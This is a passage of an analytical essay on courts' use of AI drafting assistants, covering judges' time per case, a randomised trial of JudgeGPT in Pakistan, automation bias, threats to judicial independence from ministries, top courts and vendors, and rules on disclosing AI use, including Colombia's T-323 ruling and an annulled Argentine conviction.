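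The pressure to count cases may also be stronger in China than elsewhere. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue that Chinese courts understand reliability as the performance of the whole system under central oversight, while common-law courts understand it as accuracy in the particular case, which the parties test by contesting it. A tool that improved the system's overall performance could still fail an English or American litigant who cared only about the accuracy of their own case.

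### How long a judge has for each case

Judges still have to check the work of even a good assistant, so it matters how much time they have. The table overstates that time because it assumes that judges work 250 eight-hour days a year and do nothing except decide cases.

| Judges | Caseload per judge | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, 2024 | 495 a year | 4.0 hours |
| Shenzhen, 2025 | 744 a year | 2.7 hours |
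| Pakistan, trial courts | 115 decisions a month | 1.4 hours |
| Brazil | 8.6 final rulings a working day | 0.9 hours |

The time spent on each case varies widely around these averages. Many cases are near-copies of others and take minutes, which leaves more time for the rest. Staff also do much of the reading.

Suppose the rent file has 60 pages of 300 words each. At 250 words a minute, a judge needs 72 minutes to read it once. A Shenzhen judge could read it and still have about an hour and a half for the hearing, the decision and the corrections. A Brazilian judge on the national average has 56 minutes for the whole case. She could read a 2,000-word draft in eight minutes, but she would not have time to check it against the file. She would have to rely on either the assistant's account of the file or a staff member's.

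### A trial with 1,559 judges

The best evidence on what an assistant does to a court's work comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the country's Federal Judicial Academy and tested it on 1,559 trial judges from 118 districts, about half of all the trial judges in the country. They assigned the judges at random to three groups:

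- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on using it, with six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 received only the general course.

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 128,000 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes, gives the model the ten best-matching passages, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. Judges cannot see or edit its system prompt, but the researchers published the core of it in their paper.

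Training greatly increased use. Judges who took the specific course sent about 212 prompts each, against about 25 for judges who had the tool and the general course. A court that hands out licences without teaching judges how to use them should therefore expect little use. In the survey of American federal judges' AI use that LawNext reports, 38.9% recalled being offered training and 73.8% of those attended, so only about 29% of respondents had been trained.

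The effect on output is harder to interpret. Official records count closed cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who took the specific course in the first wave, in March 2024. In a district with the median share, about 20%, courts closed 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year than they would have without the programme.

The direction of that result may well be right, but its size is hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them closed nearly a third more cases. For a judge with 115 decisions a month, that is 36 more a month, or about 330 over the first 40 weeks. The average judge on the specific course sent JudgeGPT only about 200 prompts in that time. Each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra closed case on average, yet most prompts only asked for an explanation of the law.

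Several things could account for the gap. The trained judges may also have used ChatGPT, since they were 13 points more likely than the control group to report using generative AI frequently, and even in the control group 55% did. A district's share of trained judges also probably depends on how many volunteered, which was not randomised, and keener districts may have been speeding up anyway. The researchers found that districts with different shares had looked alike beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their estimate that the tool saves $38.50 for every dollar spent is based on the same 6.3%.

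The researchers looked for a loss of quality and found none. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases fell by less than 1%, a change that is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. The study counted appeals within the district courts because higher courts will take years to rule. Appeals are also a poor measure of quality when many losing parties cannot afford to appeal, and a fluent judgment might discourage an appeal that should succeed.

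They also collected about 4,000 judgments that the judges had written before and after the courses, and had a GPT model compare each judge's earlier and later ones. The model rated the later judgment better in 59% of comparisons for judges who took the specific course and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers, who compared a sample without knowing which judgments were later, agreed with the model about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, which is decent support for the measure. But the judges chose which judgments to submit, and a GPT model may favor prose that another GPT model has polished.

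### What judges ask for

Judges in the Pakistani logs did not always follow Liu and Li's three-step order. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the conclusion and wanted the model to write, edit or format the text, as in Shenzhen. In another fifth, judges asked it to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning or write an order with little input of their own. So when judges wanted more than information, they handed over the substance about as often as they decided first. The order Liu and Li describe looks like one common habit rather than the natural way for judges to work.

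Judges still delegated little compared with their caseload. A fifth of 212 prompts is about 42 per judge, while a judge with 115 decisions a month makes more than 1,000 in 40 weeks. Even if each of those 42 prompts concerned a different case, judges would have delegated the substance to JudgeGPT in about one case in 25, not counting anything they asked ChatGPT. The course also helped by moving judges towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, where a false answer is hard to spot.

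These findings should apply to other courts with heavy caseloads and few support staff, though the judges in the trial were volunteers and worked with a model that is now old. Judges are more tempted to delegate to a stronger model, which also makes fewer errors. Judges in a system like Shenzhen's, where the assistant writes reasoning as part of the normal workflow, would presumably delegate more than judges who have to open a separate website and type a request.

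### Does a draft change who wins?

The Pakistani researchers found no sign that JudgeGPT changed how judgments treat women or religion. They did not test whether it changed how often landlords, banks or the state win, and they say their results do not rule out every kind of bias in decisions. Whether AI changes who wins is the central question about automation bias in judging, and experimental evidence on it is limited.

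Automation bias is hard to measure. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured it as the rate at which participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. That rate also counts agreement from participants who would have reached the same answer on their own. To separate them from participants who deferred to the AI, an experiment needs a group that decides without the advice and, ideally, some advice that is wrong.

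For sums of money, the pull of a draft is easy to define:

pull = (average award with the draft − average award without it) ÷ (amount in the draft − average award without it)

If judges award the landlord an average of 6,800 without a draft and 7,100 after reading a draft that proposes 8,000, the draft's pull is 300 ÷ 1,200, or 25%. The pull is zero if judges ignore the draft and 100% if they adopt it.

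AI drafts probably have some influence on judges' decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research that compares judges with automated risk scores, lists several studies of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, and of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a view one already holds. A judge who reads the draft first risks anchoring, while one who decides first risks confirmation bias when she then reads pages of reasons in her favour. Neither order is safe by itself, but a judge who writes down a figure before opening the draft can at least compare the two.

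### Models and judges on the same case

Automation bias does the most harm where the model's answers differ from those judges would have given. Posner and Saran's experiments show one such difference. They ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of four versions of a war crimes appeal, varying the defendant's character and whether precedent supported or undermined the conviction. GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent and ignore the defendant's character. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported convicting him, it upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so 40% of the time.

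Law students in an earlier version of the experiment behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran conclude that the model is probably a worse judge than the professionals, since few people would want students as judges. That inference is weaker than it seems, because students may be much worse than judges at assessing a witness or running a trial but no worse at reading a precedent, which is most of what this experiment required.

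GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the two longest documents, because they exceeded its input limit. Posner and Saran then tried newer models, several of which could process the full documents. In 12 of 14 reruns, the models remained closer to the students than to the judges. Llama 4 Scout responded to both the precedent and the defendant's character, while Gemini 3 Pro responded only to the precedent. A court that changes its base model may therefore change how its drafts treat sympathetic litigants.

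The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026), used a more ordinary dispute. A passenger sued a friend over a car crash, and the judge had to choose between Kansas law, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which has no cap. The injuries were worth $750,000. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, the law of the place of the accident. Others had a looser standard, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which in the experiment meant the state where both people lived.

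Of 61 federal judges, 52% chose the correct law. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each chose it in all 200 runs. Only older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges. Stronger models have since appeared, so a court can expect a current assistant to apply a clear legal test correctly when someone has settled the facts and supplied the relevant authorities.

This success is narrow. The model was given findings of fact, good briefs from both sides, and every case the briefs cited. In the rent dispute, by contrast, the parties disagree about whether the flat was cold, which the model cannot determine from a rule. The 200 runs are also more like one judge answering 200 times than 200 judges answering once each. If GPT-5 had misread the test, it might have made the same mistake in every run.

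It is also unclear how many of the judges' departures were mistakes. The law called for the cap in 46% of their cases, and they applied it in 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to give a badly injured woman a third of her loss, and that the looser standard arguably left them room to avoid doing so. Supreme courts in 14 American states have struck down similar caps. If an assistant drafted every such judgment and judges mostly signed the drafts, seriously injured people would receive less money even though no legislature had changed the law, a result that a legislator who voted for the cap would reasonably consider an improvement.

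In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence, and their sentences varied much less than those of 123 retired judges. More consistency would help in fields where the outcome depends too much on which judge hears the case. *Man and machine* cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges although courts had assigned the cases at random. But a shared assistant would also expose every judge to the same errors, whereas the retired judges erred in different directions.

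Posner wants humans to decide close cases. Even if such a decision amounts to a coin toss, a person should make it so that others can dispute it, he argued in a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* This is hard to arrange when an AI assistant drafts an outcome in every case, because judges would need to recognise a close case before the draft makes it look easy.

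### A test that courts could run

Courts could measure how much AI drafts influence their judges' decisions. In a randomly chosen half of a set of rent disputes, the judge would record a provisional outcome before seeing the draft. In the other half, the judge would see the draft first. If landlords won 40% of the first group and 45% of the second, the court would need about 1,500 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. It would need more if a few judges decided most of the cases.

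Shenzhen's courts handle about 2,800 cases every working day, so three thousand is not many. The planned expansion to dozens of other cities would allow a second comparison if the cities to go first were chosen at random. Some litigants would object to taking part in an experiment, but introducing an assistant for everybody at once is also an experiment, without a control group. Pakistan's judiciary has already agreed to a trial that randomly selected which judges received an AI tool.

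## What control of the system does to judicial independence

Such a trial would show how strongly drafts influence judges, but not who decided which outcomes the drafts favor. The familiar threats to judicial independence are a phone call from a minister, an unwanted transfer or a cut in pay. Whoever controls a court's AI assistant can apply gentler pressure by making some decisions take less work than others.

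Suppose the judge in the rent dispute wants to cut the rent by 40% for the three cold months. If the assistant offers a finished draft with a 20% cut, she can check and sign it in ten minutes. Her own version takes an hour, because she has to find the supporting judgments and write the reasons. Nobody has ordered her to choose 20%, but the UN's basic principles on judicial independence, which Satterthwaite quotes, cover improper interference whether it is direct or indirect. It is hard to decide when a draft that is easy to accept becomes improper pressure.

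### A ministry that owns the tool

A justice ministry that owns the assistant chooses its default settings. It could have every summary open with a proposed outcome, or list the rent owed before the tenant's defence, and either choice would look like a matter of layout. Satterthwaite warns that it is extremely difficult to separate tools that only assist judges from tools that interfere, since a summary that plays down some of the evidence may lead a judge to disregard it.

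The ministry also decides which cases the assistant covers. Suppose it provides the tool for debt and tenancy cases but not for claims against government departments, because those files contain sensitive information. Debt claims would speed up and claims against the government would wait longer, even though no one had interfered with a judgment. Yet the same restriction could protect claimants. CEPEJ wants judges to handle matters of fundamental rights, minors and detention themselves, with AI limited to technical support, which would keep drafting tools out of many cases against the state. The restriction is workable if the court gets extra judges for the slower cases. Otherwise, the ministry's decision delays cases against its own government.

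Funding influences courts more slowly. A court that relies on the assistant has a reason not to displease the ministry before the next renewal. Ministries have always paid for court buildings and clerks, and courts have still ruled against them, but a ministry can switch off an account immediately, whereas closing a courthouse takes months.

There is little evidence so far that ministries use court assistants in this way. Judges from many countries told Satterthwaite that they feared AI would weaken their ability to check government power, but she gives no example of a ministry skewing a generative tool. Her closest European example involves older software, Poland's system for allocating cases at random, which once gave a judge 56 cases in a single draw while others received few or none. A Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling on the system in 2025, partly because the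 authorities had not published its source code. Either a fault or manipulation could explain that draw, and the judge has no way to tell which.

### When the top court sets the default

A top court has a better claim than a ministry to influence how judges reason, because it can overturn their judgments. If it also controls the AI assistant that judges use for drafting, it can influence judgments before they are issued. In an appeal, both sides argue and the court publishes its reasons, but a default in the assistant applies to every tenancy draft in the country without a hearing. The default can also go beyond what the court has decided. For example, a template might use the 20% rent reduction from a ruling on one flat without hot water as the starting figure for every defect.

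China has gone furthest in this direction. Chen reports in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that an official of the Supreme People's Court wrote in 2022 that the courts' system was connected to every working judge's desk, recommended laws, drafted documents and altered what it identified as human errors in verdicts. Satterthwaite adds that Chinese AI tools monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges a reason to conform, and that the stated aim is standardisation. Both accounts mainly describe software that predates current language models, but the courts were already routinely comparing judges' decisions with a machine's.

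Sprick thinks the main risk is that AI will subtly influence judges' reasoning, and he is much less concerned about full automation. He argues that judges may be especially drawn to AI guidance in politically sensitive cases, because it is comforting to have the AI "share responsibility" for a difficult decision. In a dispute over a city's demolition of a tenant's home, for instance, a judge who followed the assistant could point to its draft if her superiors complained, whereas a judge who departed from it would have to defend her decision alone. Faxin's makers have also promised political alignment, so the answer it suggests may be the one the Party prefers. Sprick adds that other authoritarian governments may copy China's approach.

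Sprick's account of the incentives is convincing, but it does not show how judges have responded. The 2023 report on court computerisation that he cites counts courts with the software, including the 91% that had sentencing tools, but does not measure how often judges changed their minds. The top court's 2022 opinions state that AI must never replace a judge's decision, but that rule would not stop the process he describes, because a judge who takes comfort in the draft still makes the decision herself.

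### Brazil's "guided" free conviction

Brazil's National Council of Justice has members from outside the judiciary and does not hear appeals, yet its rules affect how judges reason. Ramos, in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre inteligência artificial*, calls the result "guided free conviction". Free conviction is a judge's freedom to weigh the evidence and reach her own view, provided she gives reasons. Ramos argues that the council's resolutions guide that freedom through institutional expectations, possible sanctions and judges' wish to keep a good reputation among colleagues.

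His main example is a protocol on judging with a gender perspective, which began as a recommendation in 2022 and became binding in 2023. In February 2025 the council censured a judge who had let a prosecutor make misogynistic remarks about the victim and the defence lawyer during a jury trial. It held that ignoring the protocol breached a judge's duties, but suspended the penalty because he had retired on health grounds. The case is weaker evidence of pressure on decisions than it may seem, because the judge failed to keep order at a hearing, a duty he already had under the criminal procedure code, and the council did not punish him for a legal conclusion.

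Ramos's more telling observation is that, in ordinary judgments, some judges cite the protocol in cases that, on a careful reading, fall outside it. If so, they may be showing compliance more than applying a rule. A court assistant would make that very easy because it could add the expected paragraph to every draft, and deleting the paragraph would then feel like objecting to the protocol.

Ramos does not think any of this violates judicial independence. He considers the council's influence a legitimate part of its work and wants judges to argue openly about the limits of its rules. Lenio Streck, a legal theorist Ramos discusses, doubts that an administrative body can prescribe interpretations at all. Brazil's Supreme Court has taken a middle course, striking down a council rule that banned requests made outside normal court hours to extend wiretaps, but upholding one that lists what a wiretap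 order must contain.

Under the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), users do not have to adopt an AI system's solution. But if the assistant's draft applies a binding protocol, a judge who rejects the draft must still follow the protocol. She therefore needs to know which sentences are suggestions and which reflect a rule, but a finished draft does not normally mark the difference.

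### A company that changes the model or the price

Companies that supply AI to courts usually have less reason than governments to care who wins a case, such as a rent dispute. The exceptions are cases in which the supplier or one of its customers is a party, or in which a court reviews how the state regulates the supplier. Otherwise, the supplier's influence comes mostly from decisions it makes for reasons unrelated to who wins.

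Posner and Saran found that models differ in how they treat sympathetic litigants. If a supplier replaces a court's model at the end of March, a tenant whose hearing moves into April might face a draft with a smaller rent reduction, although neither the law nor the judge has changed. A contract can require the supplier to give notice and let the court keep the old version for a while. Satterthwaite raises a slower danger, that commercial tools favour the most common ways of solving a problem, while justice sometimes requires a judge to depart from them. She also worries that trade secrecy leaves courts without enough information to assess a tool's errors and biases.

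A court that has reorganised itself around an AI tool is vulnerable to price rises. For example, a court system might pay 900,000 a year for licences and leave 40 clerks' posts empty because the assistant drafts routine orders. If each clerk costs 40,000 a year, refilling the posts would cost 1.6 million a year. The company could raise its price by more than three-quarters before rehiring became cheaper, unless a rival offered something similar. The court would probably ask the ministry for the extra money, so a price rise can also strengthen the ministry's hold over the court.

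A few judges may also have lost the habit of drafting by then, which Satterthwaite calls judicial de-skilling. The concern also appears in the Chinese debate, where a law professor quoted by Chen warned of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". To address this, the Brazilian resolution favours tools that avoid reliance on a single provider and requires contracts with technology companies to allow termination if the companies disobey Brazilian law or court orders. The threat of termination is credible only if the court has a replacement ready to use.

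### Who may read the usage log

To notice any of these pressures, a court needs records of how judges use the assistant. The same records can become a source of pressure. In Brazil, a judge may choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped to draft it, but the court's internal system must record the fact automatically, for statistics, monitoring and audit. The National Council of Justice also requires identifiable tags in the activity logs for anything that AI generates. The rules treat different records differently:

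| Record | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Entry that AI helped with a draft | The court's internal system; the provision names no readers |
| Information on AI tools that judges or their staff bought privately | The local judicial oversight office, then the national AI committee |
| Audit and monitoring reports | The bar, prosecutors and public defenders also have access |
| History of questions and prompts | Systems under contract must offer ways not to store it or to delete it |

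Reports on private tools go to the oversight offices, which also deal with complaints about judges' conduct. The national committee's monitoring of systems that break the rules is "without a disciplinary nature", but the committee may pass what it finds to the competent authority. That limit covers only the committee's monitoring, so it does not prevent a court president from opening the internal log, or an oversight office from asking for it during an inspection. Lawyers have little say in how the committee reads these records, because its members from the bar, the prosecution service, the public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote.

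Judges have reason to care who controls a court's AI system. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, points out that judges have immunity for what they do in court but still face periodic evaluation and can lose their posts. Satterthwaite relays the UN Secretary-General's concern that judges could face reprisals for departing from AI recommendations, and that administrators could use court software to impose performance targets. CEPEJ asks courts to analyse usage patterns in the second phase of adoption, but does not specify who may see the results or whether they can be used in a judge's appraisal.

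A court president who ranked judges by how often they departed from drafts would learn very little. If every judge in a court of 100 tends to reject one draft in ten, and the president looks at 40 drafts for each, about four judges will have rejected eight or more by chance alone, twice the expected rate. Judges with harder cases will also reject more drafts for good reason. A low rate is no more informative, since it could mean that the drafts are excellent or that the judge signs them unread.

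There is still a strong case for keeping the log. If a judge opened and signed 60 drafts in an hour, the losing parties deserve to have someone find out, and an appeal court may need the record to trace a false citation. Deleting prompts protects judges from curious managers but removes evidence an appeal court would want, so restricting access seems preferable. Courts should probably give managers only court-wide totals and lock the entries for individual judges, releasing them only to an appeal court or a panel of judges handling a specific complaint. The system should also record who opens the log.

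### Can a judge refuse the assistant?

CEPEJ has drawn up the most detailed protections against pressure of this kind:

- AI outputs are never binding, and judges never have to use them.
- Judges do not have to justify a departure from an AI suggestion.
- Judges should keep the right to opt out of receiving suggestions.
- Builders should not make it a priority for the model to be as persuasive as possible.

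Few governments are likely to order judges to follow a system's output, so the rule that outputs are not binding protects judges less than the rule on justification, which removes the burden of explaining a change. A screen that asked "Why did you change the proposed amount?" would take only a minute to fill in, but after a few hundred cases many judges would leave the amount alone. CEPEJ wants builders to eliminate any mechanism that obliges or pressures judges to explain themselves, which should rule out such a screen.

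The rule on persuasion is harder to apply. A fluent, confident draft with footnotes is persuasive even when persuasion is not the aim. A builder could comply more visibly by having the assistant state the weakest point of its draft or leave out the proposed outcome.

The right to opt out conflicts with another part of the same guidelines. For certainty and consistency, CEPEJ also says that procedural law should determine the system's use in advance and that judges should not have to take any step to activate it. The law could reconcile the two by deciding which types of case the assistant processes while letting each judge turn off its suggestions. But the assistant would then be on by default, and it might summarise the file for the clerk and the appeal court before the judge opts out.

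Productivity targets are the greater threat to a judge's ability to opt out of using the assistant. Suppose a judge works 2,000 hours a year and needs four hours per case without the assistant and three with it. She can close 500 cases a year without it and about 667 with it. If the court raises its target to 650, a judge who opts out entirely falls 23% short, and would have to work 2,600 hours to meet it, or 52 hours a week for 50 weeks. A judge who uses the assistant for four cases in five closes 625, 4% short of the target.

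So judges can probably still opt out in individual cases, but not altogether. In a system like Shenzhen's, which publicises caseloads per judge, refusal would quickly show up in the statistics. A log that tags every AI-assisted draft would also identify judges who refuse, because their cases would have no tag. A court that takes the opt-out seriously should credit each unassisted case with the time it takes without the assistant, so that the judge in the example would meet her target with 500 cases. The court would lose some of the promised efficiency, and the ministry that paid for the assistant might object.

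### The case for a shared line

Many lawyers would say that some of this pressure is welcome. Two tenants with equally cold flats should not get 10% and 50% off their rent because they drew different judges, and studies of asylum decisions have found differences between judges that are hard to defend. Judicial independence is meant to let judges apply the law without fear, and it never included a right to ignore the top court. Precedent and appeal already constrain every judge, and an assistant that shows a judge the settled case law gives her information she should have had anyway.

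European judges accept much of this. The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe, has been drafting an opinion on AI. The Council of Europe's *The Working Group examines the structure of the CCJE's future Opinion* says the drafters acknowledged that AI can improve legal certainty and consistency when judges use it appropriately, but may also harm independence and the right to a fair trial. The judges were due to adopt the text on 23–25 November 2026, according to the Council's *Second meeting of the Working Group to draft the CCJE Opinion*. CEPEJ goes further and lists more consistent decisions among the measurable improvements that generative AI should bring.

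An assistant can make judges' decisions more consistent without making them more correct, however. Imagine five judges who would cut the rent for the same cold flat by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The assistant's draft proposes 15%, and each judge moves halfway towards it. Their reductions become 12.5%, 17.5%, 22.5%, 27.5% and 32.5%. The gap between the harshest and the most generous judge has halved, from 40 points to 20, which is a gain in equality. But the average reduction has fallen from 30% to 22.5%, which a court that measured only consistency would miss. The fall costs the average tenant 225 on three months' rent totalling 3,000.

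Whether that loss is legitimate depends on where the 15% came from. It is legitimate if the top court set the figure in a published judgment after hearing both sides, but not if a contractor with no authority over the tenants set it to make the drafts look uniform. Judges and lawyers can also argue against a precedent in a way they cannot argue against a default. A judge who thinks the top court is wrong can say so in her reasons, and the tenant's lawyer can take those reasons to the top court. If most judges accept the default, the top court will see fewer such arguments. Judges from common-law countries told Satterthwaite that they wondered whether the law would stagnate. Judges from civil-law countries, where precedent traditionally carries less formal weight, worried that AI would follow precedent when it should not, including precedent from other countries.

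A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant state a settled line of case law only where it can cite the published judgments that settled it and any recent judgments that went the other way. That would keep most of the gain in equality, and a judge who disagreed would already have some authority to rely on.

### How judges and a ministry share control in England and Wales

Satterthwaite recommends that judges decide whether to use AI and which tools to use. England and Wales comes fairly close to this, although the government supplies much of the technology. On 9 October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It guides senior judges in their work with the Judicial Office, which supports the judiciary; His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which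 runs the courts; and the Ministry of Justice.

Judges control which AI tools they use. A central steering group chaired by the lead AI judge will assess legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use can go ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to business standards and have web access disabled. Disabling web access reduces the risk of leaks, but the assistant then cannot look up recent judgments unless it has access to a legal database.

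The government controls most of the supply of AI tools to judges. The Judicial Office, HMCTS and the ministry's AI unit have provided judges with two AI systems, according to Chambers' *Digital explainer*. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* reports that the judiciary's own guidance highlights Microsoft's Copilot Chat. HMCTS's *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) describes a separate plan for adopting AI in the agency's own services. Ministers treat judges' use of these tools as a matter for the judiciary. Asked in parliament about safeguards, Sackman (2025, *Courts*) and Levitt (2025, *Courts*), both junior ministers at the time, answered that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies on AI.

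This division protects judges well against unwanted products but less well against losing good ones. The steering group can turn down a tool the ministry offers, but it may not be able to make the ministry pay for the one it prefers. Its power over new products and uses might not cover changes Microsoft makes to the model behind an approved product, unless the group treats every significant update as a new product. The public accounts of the statement also do not explain who may read a judge's prompts. The steering group could settle that question without waiting for the ministry.

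In Italy, by contrast, the justice ministry ran the trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the judicial council then updated its guidelines based on the results, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice*. The council allowed Copilot to be used with court documents but wanted the problems it had highlighted fixed. When a ministry runs the trial, it also chooses which tool to test and what to measure. The English steering group is meant to oversee testing as well as deployment, so its judges can ask how often a draft changed the outcome before anyone buys the licences.

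## What the parties can know and contest

Judges know when a draft came from an assistant, but the parties usually see only the signed judgment. Suppose the judge in the rent dispute cuts the rent for the three cold months by 20%, and the tenant, who had asked for 40%, wants to appeal for the other 600. To argue that AI misled the judge, she would need to know that the judge used it, for which task, on which sources and with what output. If the assistant only corrected spelling, she would have no complaint about its use. If it summarised the file, she would want to check that the summary mentioned her letters about the boiler, and if it proposed the 20%, she would want to see the draft.

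Often she can appeal without knowing any of this. If the judgment states that she produced no evidence of the cold, she can point to the letters in the file, whether a person or an AI tool overlooked them. She can also challenge a judgment that cites an invented case or a repealed statute. AI use matters most where the stated reasons would look acceptable either way. Appeal courts commonly leave the size of a reduction to the first judge, who heard the parties and weighed the evidence. That reason for deference doesn't apply to a figure that came from a template, but in the judgment it looks the same as one the judge worked out.

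### What the rules let a party learn

| Rule | That AI was used | For which task | On which sources | With what output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | If the judge chooses to mention it | If the judge chooses | A public list of models, nothing per case | No right of access |
| CEPEJ guidelines | Yes | Yes, for each element of the decision | The system should show the source of each statement | Equal access for all parties |
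| Colombia, Constitutional Court (2024) | Yes | Yes | The judge must account for where the information came from | The decision must show where the AI's results appear |
| Chubut province, Argentina, top court (2026) | No duty to mention it | No duty | No duty | No duty |

CEPEJ's guidelines are recommendations, so a litigant cannot enforce them directly. Brazil's resolution, issued by the National Council of Justice, binds most of the country's courts. It requires courts to explain their use of AI in plain language and electronic case systems to display the models in use, with their versions. A Brazilian tenant could therefore find out which model her court uses, but not whether the judge used it on her case. The resolution's principles also include "contestability", the possibility of questioning and reviewing what AI produces, but this is hard for a party who has not been told that AI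 was used.

England is closer to Brazil than to Colombia, because the UK Judiciary's guidance does not generally oblige judges to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. In China, the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on judicial AI give users the right to decline AI assistance and to withdraw from it at any time. This helps a litigant using a court chatbot, but when the assistant drafts a judgment, the right belongs to the judge as the user, not to the parties. Canada's Federal Court told the public that it would not use AI for judgments or orders without consulting them first, according to *Artificial intelligence at the bench* (Socol de la Osa and Remolina, 2024).

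### A judge's case for not saying

Ferrari, a federal judge, defends letting judges decide whether to disclose their use of AI. Brazilian procedure does not require judges to reveal whether they discussed a case with colleagues or which textbooks they consulted. She argues that a duty to disclose only AI use would suggest that AI-assisted judgments are different in kind from "human" ones, when every judgment draws on many aids. She routinely uses generative AI for grammar and style, and occasionally for brainstorming, and does not mention it in her decisions. Her court has no common practice on disclosure, and she thinks litigants would get a distorted picture if only a few judges disclosed.

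Arithmetic supports Ferrari on this last point. Suppose judges use an assistant in 60 of every 100 judgments and mention it in 10. If a judgment doesn't mention AI, a party who concludes that the judge worked without it will be wrong in 50 cases out of 90. But this is an argument against voluntary disclosure, which the resolution provides for. Ferrari accepts that the benefits of disclosure depend on courts adopting it together, so she and her critics may disagree less about the goal than about who should act first.

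The comparison with colleagues and textbooks is weaker. The losing party can read the same textbook, and a colleague's bad advice affects one case, while an assistant's default affects every case of its type. Her own uses are also the easiest to defend. Few parties would care that software fixed a judge's grammar, and a rule could exempt grammar fixes but cover summaries, case-law searches and proposed outcomes.

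She is right to worry about stigma. Socol de la Osa and Remolina quote US Chief Justice John Roberts, who cites studies showing that the public persistently believes human decisions are fairer than a machine's. Some losing parties would appeal because of the label alone, but a court can refuse appeals that identify no error, as Argentine courts have begun to do. Courts depend on public trust, so keeping quiet about their use of AI because the public would disapprove seems a poor policy, particularly since litigants can also find out by accident.

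A judge may not know that AI was used on her ruling, which weakens any rule that relies on her word. Two US federal judges told the courts' administrative office in 2025 that an intern and a clerk had used AI on rulings the judges then signed. One of the judges had forbidden it (The Washington Times, 2025). The automatic record that Brazil requires would be more reliable than a judge's word, if parties could see the entry for their own case.

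### Colombia's judgment T-323

The leading ruling on a judge's use of a chatbot is the Colombian Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). A mother living in extreme poverty had sued a health insurer on behalf of her autistic son, seeking to have it waive his co-payments, cover transport to his therapy and guarantee his treatment. She won on the payments and the transport, and in January 2023 an appeal judge upheld that decision. After giving his reasons, he announced that he would consult ChatGPT 3.5, and he copied its answers to his questions into the judgment.

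The Constitutional Court reviewed the case partly to decide whether a judge or a machine had ruled on it, and whether the reasons were sound or hallucinated. An outside lawyer asked the court to strike out the ChatGPT passage, which he said misstated statute and precedent. The court found no breach of due process. The chatbot had not replaced the judge, who had stated his position, identified the constitutional rules and relevant precedent, and resolved the case before using it. He had also kept the child's name and medical history out of his questions. But the court found that he had not fully met the standards of transparency and responsibility.

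It then set out twelve principles for the whole judiciary. Transparency means that a decision must show clearly how the judge used AI, to what extent, and where the results appear, so that the parties can effectively contest them. A court must also name someone who can hear people's concerns and assess what the AI contributed. The court gave the judiciary's administrative body four months to issue guidance, and urged it to find ways to identify cases in which judges had used AI.

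The inference about order is the weak step in the reasoning. A written judgment shows the order in which a judge presents her reasons, which may differ from the order in which she reached them. A judge who asked a chatbot first could still write up the case in the sequence the court approved. The logs from the Pakistani trial suggest that this is a real possibility, since judges there left the substance to the AI about as often as they decided first. In this case the inference was probably safe, because the judge was confirming a result that another judge had already reached. He also told the parties more than most judges do, which gave the court something to criticise.

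### The conviction that was ready to copy and paste

In Argentina, appeal judges found out by accident that a judge in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, had used generative AI to prepare a judgment. In June 2025 the judge sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for burglary. The defence appealed against the assessment of the evidence and the sentence, but did not mention AI. While reading the judgment, the appeal judges noticed a stray line just above section IV that introduced the section as re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste.

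Section IV dealt with the defence's objections to the two most important pieces of evidence, the neighbours' camera footage and an expert's comparison of it with the accused and his car. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial. Nobody knew which assistant the judge had used or what he had asked it, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. The text included the names of people in the case, despite the province's confidentiality rules, and the leftover line suggested that he had barely checked it. Judge Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, admitted that the court would never have discovered the AI use without that line.

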